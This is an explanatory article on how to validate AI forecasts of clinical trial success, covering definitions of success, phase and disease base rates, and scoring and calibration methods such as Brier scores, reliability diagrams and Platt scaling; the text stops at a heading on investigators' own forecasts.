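# Validating AI forecasts of clinical trial success before they guide drug development decisions

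## What trial success means and where its probability is used

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to test it on people in a series of clinical trials that usually takes eight to ten years. Most candidates do not complete the series. After each trial, the company decides whether to pay for the next, based partly on an estimate of how likely the drug is to succeed. These estimates have traditionally come from historical averages and the judgement of the company's staff. Some now come from AI systems: statistical models fitted to past trials, language models that process the scientific literature, and simulations that test a drug on virtual patients. Validating these forecasts means finding out whether the stated probabilities are accurate enough to act on, preferably before a company relies on them to cancel a drug.

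Validation has to start with a definition of success, because "a 60% chance of success" can refer to at least five different events, some of which happen several times as often as others.

### From the first human test to approval

The basic unit is the programme, which is one drug in development for one disease. A drug in development for both asthma and eczema counts as two programmes.

A programme normally passes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 is mainly a test of safety and dose. It usually involves 20 to 100 healthy volunteers, according to *Artificial Clinic Intelligence (ACI)*, though cancer drugs often go straight to patients because they are too toxic for healthy people. In Phase 2 some 100 to 300 people with the disease take the drug, and the company looks for a first sign that it works. Phase 3 is the large confirmatory stage, with several hundred to several thousand patients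 at many hospitals. Researchers assign each patient at random to the new drug or to a comparison, which may be a placebo or an existing treatment. (Many Phase 2 trials randomise as well.)

Every such trial is judged by its primary endpoint, a measurement chosen before the trial starts. In a cancer trial it might be the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies; in a heart trial, the number of heart attacks and strokes. The measurement is chosen in advance because a trial records dozens of things, and a few of them will look good by chance. A trial usually meets its primary endpoint if the drug group does better and a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing.

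If Phase 3 goes well, the company applies to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The regulator reviews the trials, the manufacturing and the proposed label, and decides whether the drug works for the stated use and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA approved 90.6% of the applications in one large industry dataset from 2011 to 2020. Most unsuccessful programmes end before this stage, largely because the company decides to stop them.

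A go/no-go decision is a choice to fund the next stage of a programme or stop it. A "go" after Phase 2 commits the company to the largest and most expensive trial of the series and exposes hundreds or thousands of patients to a drug that may not help them. If the company stops the programme, usually nobody finds out whether the drug would have worked.

### How the probability enters a valuation

Companies commonly value a drug programme by multiplying each future sum of money by the probability that it will be paid or received. In an invented example, a programme is about to enter Phase 2. That trial costs $40 million, Phase 3 would cost $200 million, and an approved drug would bring in $1,000 million after the costs of making and selling it, with all sums in today's money. The company puts the chance of reaching Phase 3 at 30%, and the chance of approval from there at 50%.

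The revenue then arrives with probability 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, so its expected value is $150 million. The company always pays $40 million for Phase 2, and it pays for Phase 3 with probability 0.30, which adds an expected cost of $60 million. The programme's expected value is $150 million − $100 million = $50 million, so it goes ahead.

Suppose an AI system estimates the chance of getting out of Phase 2 at 10%. The expected revenue is then $50 million, the expected costs of the two trials are $40 million and $20 million, and the programme is worth −$10 million, so the company should stop. The break-even point is a little above 13%, so an error of a few percentage points near it can change the decision, even if nobody asked the forecaster for a recommendation.

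Calculations like this are an ordinary use of success rates, and Schuhmacher and colleagues list project planning and return calculations among the things companies do with them. The example also shows why the choice of event matters. The 30% is the chance that the programme *moves to Phase 3*. If an analyst instead enters a 45% forecast that the Phase 2 trial will *meet its primary endpoint*, the programme's calculated value rises from $50 million to $95 million only because the analyst used the probability of a different event.

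### Five events with one name

**The trial runs to completion.** *The Current Landscape of Clinical Trials* reports that the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov listed 204,437 completed trials and 24,826 terminated ones in March 2025, so about 89% of the two groups combined had finished. For industry trials in 2025, the share was about 81%. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, written for the data company Citeline, counted 4,364 that completed or had already met their endpoints and 1,002 that their sponsors terminated.

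Trial completion has little to do with whether the drug works. *Determinants of clinical trial failure in multiple sclerosis* compares "failed" trials with those that "normally ended", so a trial can run its full course, find no benefit and still not count as failed. Size was one of the strongest predictors in that study. Trials with 50 or more centres had about a tenth of the odds of failing, after adjustment for other factors. A model trained on labels like these would learn much more about recruitment and logistics than about pharmacology.

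**The trial meets its primary endpoint.** This is the closest of the five to a scientific result, and is much rarer than completion. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026) reports that 36% of industry trials completed in 2025 met their primary endpoints, up from 33% the year before.

That 36% is hard to interpret because its denominator includes trials without a known result. Muscara and Noll break down cancer trials by company. Merck & Co completed 123, of which 33 met the endpoint, 13 missed it, 34 had no clear result either way, 40 had not yet reported, and 3 had nothing to evaluate. The published success rate is 33 out of 123, or 26.8%, but among the 46 trials with a clear answer it is 72%. The true rate, once every trial has reported, is presumably between the two. The choice of denominator can therefore change whether a forecaster appears to beat "the industry average".

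Many academic trials also finish without succeeding. *The Outcome and Impact of Academic Cancer Clinical Trials* covers 350 Canadian trials that closed between 2015 and 2024. Only 31 closed early, mostly because too few patients joined, but just 156 (44%) were positive. Another 124 were negative, and about a fifth had no reported results. In a smaller sample, *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* finds a statistically significant result in 25 of 50 trials (10 of the 15 run by industry and 15 of the 35 run by academic investigators). That sample excludes 31 other trials that had no report on the primary outcome.

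**The programme moves to the next phase.** Most published success rates measure this event, which is a decision by the company rather than a finding about the drug. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) counts a programme as a success in a phase if the sponsor goes on to the next one. Companies rarely announce that they have stopped a programme, so researchers infer it when they see no further activity. The paper counts a programme as stopped if nothing followed within 360 days after the end of Phase 1, 540 days after Phase 2 or 900 days after Phase 3.

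**The drug wins approval.** Studies define even this differently. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* counts a Phase 3 trial as a success only if the FDA approved the drug and it stayed on the market. Schuhmacher and colleagues count only a drug's first approval, not later ones for other diseases. They describe the usual industry term, "probability of technical and regulatory success", as covering the company's own market benchmarks as well as the regulator's standards. A probability reported under that term may therefore already include a commercial judgement.

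Success can mean that a drug earns back its cost. Approval rates are a poor guide to this kind of success. Of the 18 large companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, AbbVie had the lowest approval rate, 8.1%, but sales of its anti-inflammatory drug Humira came to nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023.

A programme can reach a later one of the five without reaching every earlier one. A company may continue after a missed endpoint because one group of patients seemed to benefit. A trial may stop early because the drug works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong. For that reason, Wong and colleagues do not count early stops with positive results as failures.

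### Three hard cases

Suppose a small company runs out of money halfway through Phase 2 and stops the trial before anyone measures the primary endpoint. The trial did not complete and the programme did not advance, but the endpoint was neither met nor missed. There is therefore no result against which to score a forecast that the drug had a 70% chance of meeting that endpoint, and the sensible course is to void the forecast.

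Epistemic AI (2026), a company that analyses trial data with AI, reported that strategic business decisions are the leading reason for terminations in Phases 2 and 3. However, "business reasons" is the sponsor's own description, and a company is more likely to find that a programme no longer fits its strategy when the early data look weak. If evaluators void every such case, they may exclude failures that were not reported as such and make overly optimistic forecasters look more accurate than they are.

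A trial can also meet its endpoint with a benefit too small to matter. In another example with invented numbers, patients notice a change of about 10 points on a symptom scale from 0 to 100, and a drug improves the score by 1 point. If individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 20, a trial with 200 patients in each group will very probably miss its endpoint, while a trial of the same drug with 10,000 in each group will very probably meet it. A forecast that this endpoint will be met therefore depends partly on the trial's size, and it gives the company little information about whether doctors will prescribe the drug or insurers will pay for it.

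When two companies with drugs for the same disease merge, the new management may drop one of the drugs even if it completed Phase 2 and met its endpoint. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* would class this as a "commercial failure", meaning that development ceased for two years or more, as distinct from a "medical failure", where the drug proved unsafe or missed its endpoint. Phase-transition statistics count both as zero, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the trial result looks wrong if scored against transitions. If another company buys the drug and restarts development three years later, a rule based on 540 days of silence will already have recorded the drug as stopped.

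A checkable forecast has to name the event, the date by which it should happen, the source used to decide whether it happened, and how the forecast is treated if the trial stops before the measurement. For example, "This Phase 3 trial will report a statistically significant result on its primary endpoint by the end of 2027, void if it stops before the analysis" can be checked, but "This drug has a 60% chance" can't, because it doesn't say what should happen or by when.

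### Base rates by phase and disease

A base rate is the share of comparable past trials or programmes that succeeded. It is the obvious starting point for any forecast and baseline for an AI system to beat. Estimates from the large analyses differ by a factor of two.

| Data | What was counted | Phase 1 to 2 | Phase 2 to 3 | Phase 3 to approval | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2022, Schuhmacher and colleagues | Drugs of 18 large companies, to first approval | – | – | – | 14.3% |
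| 2011–2020, industry analysis | Programmes, phase by phase | 52.0% | 28.9% | 52.4% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2015, industry analysis | Programmes, phase by phase | 63.2% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 9.6% |
| 2000–2015, Wong and colleagues | Programmes, followed through | 66.4% | 48.6% | 59.0% | 13.8% |
| 2000–2015, Wong and colleagues | Same data, phase by phase | – | – | – | 6.9% |

The 2011–2020 row uses data from 9,704 programmes at 1,779 companies, as restated by Schuhmacher and colleagues. Its 52.4% multiplies the 57.8% chance of reaching an application by the 90.6% chance of approval after that. For Wong and colleagues, the table uses 48.6% for the step from Phase 2 to Phase 3 instead of the 58.3% they printed. Their results for individual diseases average to 48.6% when weighted by the number of programmes, and only that value reproduces their overall 13.8%.

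The industry analyses agree that most programmes end in Phase 2. This is the first serious test of whether the drug helps patients, and fewer than a third pass it. Half or more of programmes advance from Phase 1. Yet Muscara and Noll found that, among companies that completed at least 40 trials in 2025, the share of Phase 1 trials with a met primary endpoint ranged from 3% to 47%. Many Phase 1 trials have no outcome that could count as meeting an endpoint, and companies often do not publish the results of those that do. Phase 1 can therefore look like one of the easiest phases or one of the hardest, depending on whether the analyst counts programmes that advance or trials with a met primary endpoint.

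Success rates vary even more by disease area than by phase. Wong and colleagues found that 3.4% of cancer programmes that entered Phase 1 reached approval, compared with 15.0% for central nervous system disorders, 19.6% for metabolic and hormonal disease, 25.5% for cardiovascular disease and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious disease. Psychiatry had an overall success rate of 6.2% in the 2006–2015 analysis, the lowest outside cancer according to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*.

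More recent figures by disease exist, but they measure how often trials meet their primary endpoint. In 2025, the rate was 75.7% for influenza vaccine trials, 41.8% for obesity, 35.4% for non-small cell lung cancer (the common type) and 27.7% for head and neck cancer, again with unreported trials in the denominator. Muscara and Noll list only diseases with at least 25 successful trials, so diseases for which almost nothing works are missing.

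Base rates also change over time. Wong and colleagues found that the success rate in cancer fell to 1.7% in 2012 and had risen to 8.3% by 2015. A model trained on one decade's trials may therefore start from the wrong base rate in the next.

### Why the counting method changes the answer

Wong and colleagues estimated success rates of both 13.8% and 6.9% from one dataset of about 186,000 trials. The two estimates differ mainly because of missing records.

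Suppose 100 programmes enter Phase 1, 60 go on to Phase 2, 30 to Phase 3, and 15 win approval. The true success rate is 15%, but the database has no record of the Phase 2 trials of ten programmes that later reached Phase 3. An analyst who calculates a rate for each phase separately and multiplies the results sees 50 of 100 programmes move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, 20 of those 50 move on to Phase 3, and 15 of the 30 in Phase 3 win approval. Her estimate is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 10%. An analyst who follows each programme through infers that the ten must have passed Phase 2 because they reached Phase 3, fills in the missing records, and gets 15%.

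Filling in gaps assumes that no company skips a phase, but some do. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, for example, skipped Phase 2. Wong and colleagues argue that counting such a case as a Phase 2 success is a fair approximation, because a company skips the phase only when its Phase 1 data are compelling. Schuhmacher and colleagues also criticize phase-by-phase counting because it poorly handles trials that merge two phases, which have become more common.

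Following programmes through also introduces a bias. Multiplying the three phase rates in the followed-through row of the table gives about 19%, whereas the overall figure is 13.8%. The overall figure excludes programmes that were still running when the data ended in October 2015 but includes every programme that had already stopped. Phase 1 failures come early and approvals come late, so a count taken partway through overrepresents failures.

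The 14.3% from Schuhmacher and colleagues and the 13.8% from Wong and colleagues measure different things, so the 14.3% does not confirm the 13.8%. Schuhmacher and colleagues divided first approvals by the number of drugs tested, so they count a drug that failed in five diseases and won approval in a sixth as one success, while Wong and colleagues count it as one success and five failures. When Wong and colleagues looked only at each drug's lead disease, their overall rate rose to 21.6% and their rate for cancer rose from 3.4% to 11.4%. The 14.3% is also an average of 18 company rates, which range from 8.1% to 22.8%. Pooling the companies gives 274 approvals for 2,092 drugs, or 13.1%. Some of those drugs entered trials too late to have won approval by 2022, and some of the approvals went to drugs that started before 2006.

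The same issues arise in other papers. The review *Need for NAMs* gathers 60 estimates of clinical failure from 25 publications, with samples ranging from 58 to 21,143 drugs. There is no single "industry base rate", so a forecast should be compared with a base rate for the same event, unit and period. A 10% forecast for a cancer programme is well above a base rate of 3.4% but slightly below one of 11.4%.

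### How companies use AI forecasts now

In an October 2026 Reuters story, carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL as *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, firms that sell trial simulations said drugmakers use them to choose which programmes to take forward and to value companies they might buy. Some of the simulations take a month or less, while a real trial takes years. Alex Devereson, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, was more modest, saying that drugmakers are "dipping their toes" into the practice, for instance to assess a drug before committing capital to it. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) lists portfolio decision-making among the areas where AI has a growing impact. None of these sources reports how many programmes companies have funded or stopped because of a forecast, and the firms selling simulations have an interest in making the practice sound established.

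Using AI to forecast whether a drug will succeed in trials is different from using AI to design the drug, and evidence that AI does one well doesn't show that it does the other well. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three years, a much higher rate than for comparable programmes. In Phase 2 they did no better than the others. The sample was small, and industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, similarly describe AI-derived drugs as running into the usual Phase 2 bottleneck. These results matter to forecasting only because they raise the question of which base rate a forecaster should apply to an AI-designed drug, and too few such drugs are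 in late trials to answer it.

The Reuters story also shows how the five events get mixed up in practice. The Danish start-up BioinvestGPT gave the agency its predictions for several prominent trials before the results came out, and the article credits it with five correct out of six. The five include a missed trial goal for one drug, "success" for two vaccines, and "a weak clinical benefit" for a heart drug. A trial can meet its endpoint and still show only a weak benefit, so a scorer who had written down one definition of success in July might have reached a different count.

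Drugmakers quoted in the longer text of *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) were cautious. Andy Plump, head of research at Takeda, did not think AI was near making "definitive predictions"; BioinvestGPT had forecast failure for two of his company's trials. Diana Gallagher of Biogen, whose lupus drug had also been forecast to fail, pointed out that only two biologic drugs have ever won approval for lupus, so an algorithm trained on history could be prone to predict a negative result. This tendency may be a flaw in the algorithm, or it may be a correct use of the base rate, since a low probability for the next lupus drug is reasonable if few have worked. One trial result cannot show which is true; that takes many forecasts, scored by how much they improve on predicting the average success rate every time.

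## Ranking, calibration and improvement on the base rate

In an invented example, an AI system forecasts whether ten trials will meet their primary endpoints. The five trials it gives a 95% chance all succeed, and the five it gives an 85% chance all fail. Every success received a higher forecast than every failure, so the ranking is perfect. But the forecasts add up to nine expected successes, and only five trials succeeded.

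Discrimination (ranking successes above failures) and calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) are separate properties. A valuation needs both because it depends on the probability itself. Research on AI forecasts of trials has mostly measured discrimination. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, knew of no study in that literature that reported a Brier score or a reliability diagram, two standard checks on probabilities.

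### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of trials for which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. It is misleading when most trials end the same way. The approval rate for cancer programmes is 3.4%, so anyone who always predicts failure will be right 96.6% of the time without knowing anything about the drugs. A forecast of 51% is also scored the same as one of 99%.

Better probabilities can lower accuracy if the decision threshold is not 50%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, corrected the probabilities of a model that diagnoses ovarian tumours. Its Brier score improved, but its accuracy at the recommended 10% threshold for advanced surgery fell markedly.

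AUC avoids the problem of unequal outcomes by comparing pairs. The analyst takes every pair of one success and one failure, and counts 1 if the success had the higher forecast, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise:

AUC = (sum over all pairs) ÷ (number of successes × number of failures)

The ten trials make 25 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast probability in every pair, so the AUC is 1.0. A forecaster who gives every trial the same probability gets 0.5, however rare success is.

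But AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the system's forecasts had been 15% and 5% instead of 95% and 85%, its AUC would still be 1.0. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of cardiovascular risk that had AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776 when tested on 2 million British patients. The model with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for treatment, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated model would have selected 110.

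### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Let *p* be the forecast for a trial and *y* its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier score is the average squared difference over *n* trials:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

In the example, each success contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 and each failure 0.85² = 0.7225, for an average score of 0.3625. A forecaster who knows nothing about the drugs and always says 50% scores 0.25 on any set of trials, which is better than the system scores despite ranking the trials perfectly.

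The squared difference has a useful property. If a trial's true chance of success is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, because a forecaster can't expect to gain by stating anything other than the true chance. The average absolute difference lacks this property. For a trial with a true chance of 60%, a forecast of 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48 and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.40, so that measure would favour overconfident forecasters.

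The term q(1 − q) is error that no forecaster can avoid, and its size depends on the trials, so a Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. In Fezzi's data on Phase 3 cancer trials, a constant forecast of completion scores 0.193 if every early stop counts as a failure to complete, but 0.057 if the only early stops kept in the data are those for lack of efficacy. A model that scores 0.10 would beat the constant forecast under the first definition and do worse than it under the second.

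The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but punishes confident errors more:

Log score = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The ten forecasts have an average log penalty of 0.97, compared with 0.69 for always forecasting 50%. Brier and log penalties differ most for forecasts near 0 and 1, which matters for drugs that a company is about to stop developing. Suppose a drug succeeds after one forecaster gave it a 3% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier penalties are almost equal, at 0.94 and 1.00, but their log penalties are 3.5 and 6.9.

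A single forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong makes the average log score infinite. In a comparison of solar flare forecasts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log score. An evaluator who uses the log score should decide beforehand how to treat such forecasts, for instance limiting all forecasts to between 0.5% and 99.5%.

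### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score can be bad because the forecaster can't tell good drugs from bad ones, or because the probabilities are too high or too low. To separate the causes, the analyst groups trials that received the same forecast. Group *k* has *n*ₖ trials, a forecast of *p*ₖ and a success frequency of *o*ₖ, and *o* is the success frequency of all the trials together. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) writes the split as

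Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The calibration term, (1/n) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)², measures the gap between forecasts and success frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution, (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)², measures how far the groups' success frequencies differ from the average, so higher is better. Uncertainty, o(1 − o), depends only on the outcomes and equals the score of a forecaster who always states the average success rate. A forecaster beats that score only if resolution exceeds the calibration term, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out.

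For the ten trials, the calibration term is 0.3625, and resolution and uncertainty are both 0.25. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, so the system's resolution is as high as possible, and its entire error comes from the calibration term.

The split works well when forecasts take only a few values. If every trial has a different forecast, each group contains one trial, every success frequency is 0 or 1, and any forecaster appears to have perfect resolution. Analysts therefore group similar forecasts together, but then the formula is no longer exact and the result depends on how they choose the groups.

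### Choosing the comparison forecast

The Brier skill score expresses improvement over a comparison forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ comparison's Brier score)

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one that only matches the comparison forecast, and negative for one that does worse. Half of the ten trials succeeded, so forecasting the base rate of 50% for every trial gives a Brier score of 0.25. The system's Brier score is 0.3625, so its skill score is 1 − 0.3625/0.25 = −0.45.

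That comparison uses the success rate of the test trials, *o*, which nobody knew in advance. A constant forecast of *r* scores *o*(1 − *o*) + (*r* − *o*)². If the historical rate had been 30%, forecasting it for every trial would have scored 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, and the system's skill would have been −0.25. Evaluators should state which rate they use. The historical rate is the fairer choice, because a company could have used it at the time.

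Always forecasting 50% is too easy to beat when one outcome is more common than the other. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) compared investigators' forecasts with both 50% and a historical rate. On primary outcomes, the investigators had a Brier score of 0.25, despite an AUC of about 0.76. The paper also examined whether trials would finish on time. Only 13.4% did, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, while forecasting the historical rate of 27.3% scores 0.14. A forecaster who scored 0.20 would beat the 50% forecast but do worse than the historical rate.

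Language models' forecasts can also look more skilful against 50% than against the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models for probabilities on prediction-market questions, without letting them search for information. On the later questions, four Claude models from the second half of 2025 scored 0.183 to 0.192. Their skill was 23% to 27% relative to a constant forecast of 50%, but only 11% to 15% relative to the base rate, which scored about 0.216. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, which was better than 50% but worse than the base rate.

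Even the overall base rate can be too weak a comparison, because a model can beat it using only the trial's phase. Suppose 30 of 100 Phase 2 trials succeed, and 60 of 100 Phase 3 trials. A model that predicts 30% for every Phase 2 trial and 60% for every Phase 3 trial has a Brier score of 0.225, against 0.2475 for a constant forecast of 45%. That gives it a skill of 9% and an AUC of 0.65, although it contains no information about any drug. Its skill is zero when compared with the base rate for each phase. It can't help a company choose between two Phase 2 drugs, because it gives both the same 30% chance.

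An evaluator should match the base rate to the trial's phase and disease area, and choose it before the results are known. If the company has forecasts from its own staff, the evaluator should also score those on the same trials, because scores from different sets of trials are not comparable.

### Reliability diagrams and their summaries

A reliability diagram shows which forecast probabilities are too high or too low. It plots the forecast probability on the horizontal axis and the success rate of trials given that forecast on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points below it show forecasts that were too high.

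When forecasts take many values, the analyst has to sort them into bins, and small changes to the bins can change the reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams. Their alternative determines the bins from the data. It sorts the forecasts in ascending order and merges neighbours whenever the higher forecast has the lower success rate, until the success rate never falls as the forecast rises.

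Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of trials in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |oₖ − pₖ|

where *p*ₖ is now the average forecast in the bin. With ten equal bins the invented system has an ECE of 0.45. With five bins, the 85% and 95% forecasts share a bin and the ECE is 0.40, because the small underestimate for the successes offsets part of the overestimate for the failures. ECE does not show whether forecasts are too high or too low. It also gives a perfect 0 to anyone who states the correct base rate every time, so it can't show that a forecaster is useful.

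The calibration slope and intercept describe the direction of the errors. They use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The analyst fits

log-odds of success = a + b × (log-odds of the forecast)

The slope, *b*, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and *a* = 0, trials forecast at 90% succeed 75% of the time, and those forecast at 10% succeed 25%. To estimate the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes *b* at 1 and fits only *a*, which should be 0. With an intercept of −1, forecasts are too high overall, and trials forecast at 60% succeed about 36% of the time.

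The calibration slope and intercept can't describe every calibration curve. The slope can be near 1 and the intercept near 0 even when forecasts are too high in the middle of the range and too low on either side. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) warn about this, but accept slope and intercept alone for datasets too small to support a full curve.

### Recalibration

Systematic errors of this kind are often easy to correct. The most common method, Platt scaling, uses the slope equation as a correction:

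1. Collect forecasts and outcomes for past trials that played no part in building the model.
2. Convert each forecast *p* to log-odds, *z* = ln(p/(1 − p)). Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so they need a cap first.
3. Find the *a* and *b* for which the corrected forecasts, 1/(1 + e^−(a + bz)), have the lowest log score on those trials. The model itself does not change.
4. Apply the same *a* and *b* to new forecasts, and judge the result only on trials that were not used in step 3. Fezzi does this by splitting the trials in half and correcting each half with values from the other.

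The simplest version of step 3 fails on the ten-trial example. The forecasts perfectly separate the successes from the failures, so a larger *b* always fits better, and the corrected forecasts go to 0% and 100%. Platt's original method prevents this by using less extreme targets than 1 and 0. *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives the targets for N₊ successes and N₋ failures as (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a success and 1/(N₋ + 2) for a failure. Here these are 6/7 and 1/7, so the correction turns 95% into 86% and 85% into 14%. The Brier score falls from 0.3625 to 0.02, but this is no evidence about the next ten trials, since the correction was fitted to these ten.

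Platt scaling cannot add ranking skill. As long as *b* is positive, a higher forecast stays higher after the correction, so AUC stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 trials a 90% chance and 50 others a 70% chance, and 20 in each group succeed. The Brier score is 0.41. Platt scaling sets *b* to zero and turns every forecast into 40%, which lowers the score to 0.24, the same as forecasting the base rate for every trial. Recalibration did more for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a language model that scored worse than a constant forecast in Fezzi's test before the correction and better after it.

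A calibration correction has to be fitted to forecasts from the same system it will adjust. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that their language-model system was too cautious. Multiplying its log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%, made it significantly more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same multiplier to a different set of language-model forecasts, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

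Some recalibration methods make forecasts worse at ranking trials. Histogram binning replaces each forecast with the success frequency of its bin, so it gives every trial in a bin the same forecast. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which a version of this method had looked best on calibration error. Across seven image classifiers on one standard dataset, the method cut the calibration term by about 85%, but more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of wrong answers from 5% to 11%. A vendor that reports only an improved expected calibration error (ECE) may have made its forecasts less useful.

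### How many trials a calibration test needs

If a forecaster says 60% for each of *n* independent trials and is right about the probability, the observed success rate will still vary by chance. The 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/n)

With 25 trials the margin is 19 points, so any success rate from about 41% to 79% is consistent with a perfectly calibrated forecast of 60%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a forecaster who predicts 60% when the true rate is 45% would still pass the test.

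| Trials forecast at 60% | 95% margin | Chance of missing a true rate of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 points | 62% |
| 50 | 14 points | 39% |
| 100 | 10 points | 13% |
| 200 | 7 points | 1% |

A test on 25 trials with the same forecast would miss this 15-point error more often than not. If forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, a test needs 1,000 trials to have 100 in each.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem with patients instead of trials. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients at a time. Among patients with a forecast of 90%, the estimated frequency of the event ranged from about 60% to 100%. Estimating the calibration slope precisely required 949 patients, 408 of whom had the event, whereas estimating the AUC precisely required only 347 patients. A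 study large enough to show that a forecaster ranks well can therefore be far too small to show that its probabilities are right.

A common rule of thumb is to validate a model on at least 100 events, and Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend 200 or more if possible. At the industry's 28.9% rate of moving from Phase 2 to Phase 3, 200 successes would require about 690 programmes. At a 3.4% approval rate for cancer programmes, 100 approvals would require about 2,900. The 18 large companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied won an average of about 15 approvals each, and none could have validated approval forecasts on its own record alone.

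Trials are also not fully independent. Several companies often test drugs that act on the same biological target, and if that target is irrelevant to the disease, all the drugs fail. Suppose 100 trials fall into 20 groups of five, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The 100 trials then carry about as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 45 independent trials, and the margin of error for 60% forecasts grows from 10 points to 14.

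### Calibration by phase and disease area

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated for each type of trial. Suppose it gives each of 100 cancer trials and 100 vaccine trials a 40% chance of success, and 20 of the cancer trials and 60 of the vaccine trials succeed. The overall success rate is 40%, so the point on the reliability diagram is on the diagonal. A company that used these forecasts would overvalue its cancer drugs and undervalue its vaccines. The same can happen with phases, if a model overestimates success rates in Phase 2 and underestimates them in Phase 3.

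There are too few trials to draw a separate calibration diagram for each combination of phase and disease area. With three phases and ten disease areas, 600 trials leave an average of 20 per combination. Even if all 20 have a forecast of 60%, the margin of error on their success rate is 21 points. If each of the 30 combinations is tested with a 5% false-positive rate, the probability that at least one looks miscalibrated by chance is 79%. Adding older trials would increase the numbers, but a correction based on them may be out of date.

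A compromise is to let the disease areas share information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does this for forecasting questions from nine sources. It fits one slope and one intercept to all the questions, plus an adjustment for each source, and penalises large adjustments. For trials, each disease area could have its own adjustment. Suppose the shared correction leaves a forecast of 40% unchanged, but only 1 of 10 trials in one disease area succeeded. With a penalty equal to the square of the adjustment, the corrected forecast is 24%, between the model's 40% and the observed 10%. If 10 of 100 trials had succeeded, the corrected forecast would be 13%.

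To avoid overcorrecting from small samples, this method corrects least where a company has the least evidence. If a model is far too optimistic about a rare disease with ten past trials, most of its forecasts for that disease will stay too high until results from more trials are available.

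## How well experts have predicted trial results

Companies, research funders and ethics committees have long relied on specialists to judge which treatments are promising, so AI forecasts should be compared with expert judgement as well as with a base rate. Researchers have scored expert forecasts in several studies, but most of the forecasters were academic doctors, so the results apply only indirectly to people who run drug company portfolios.

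### Investigators forecasting their own trials

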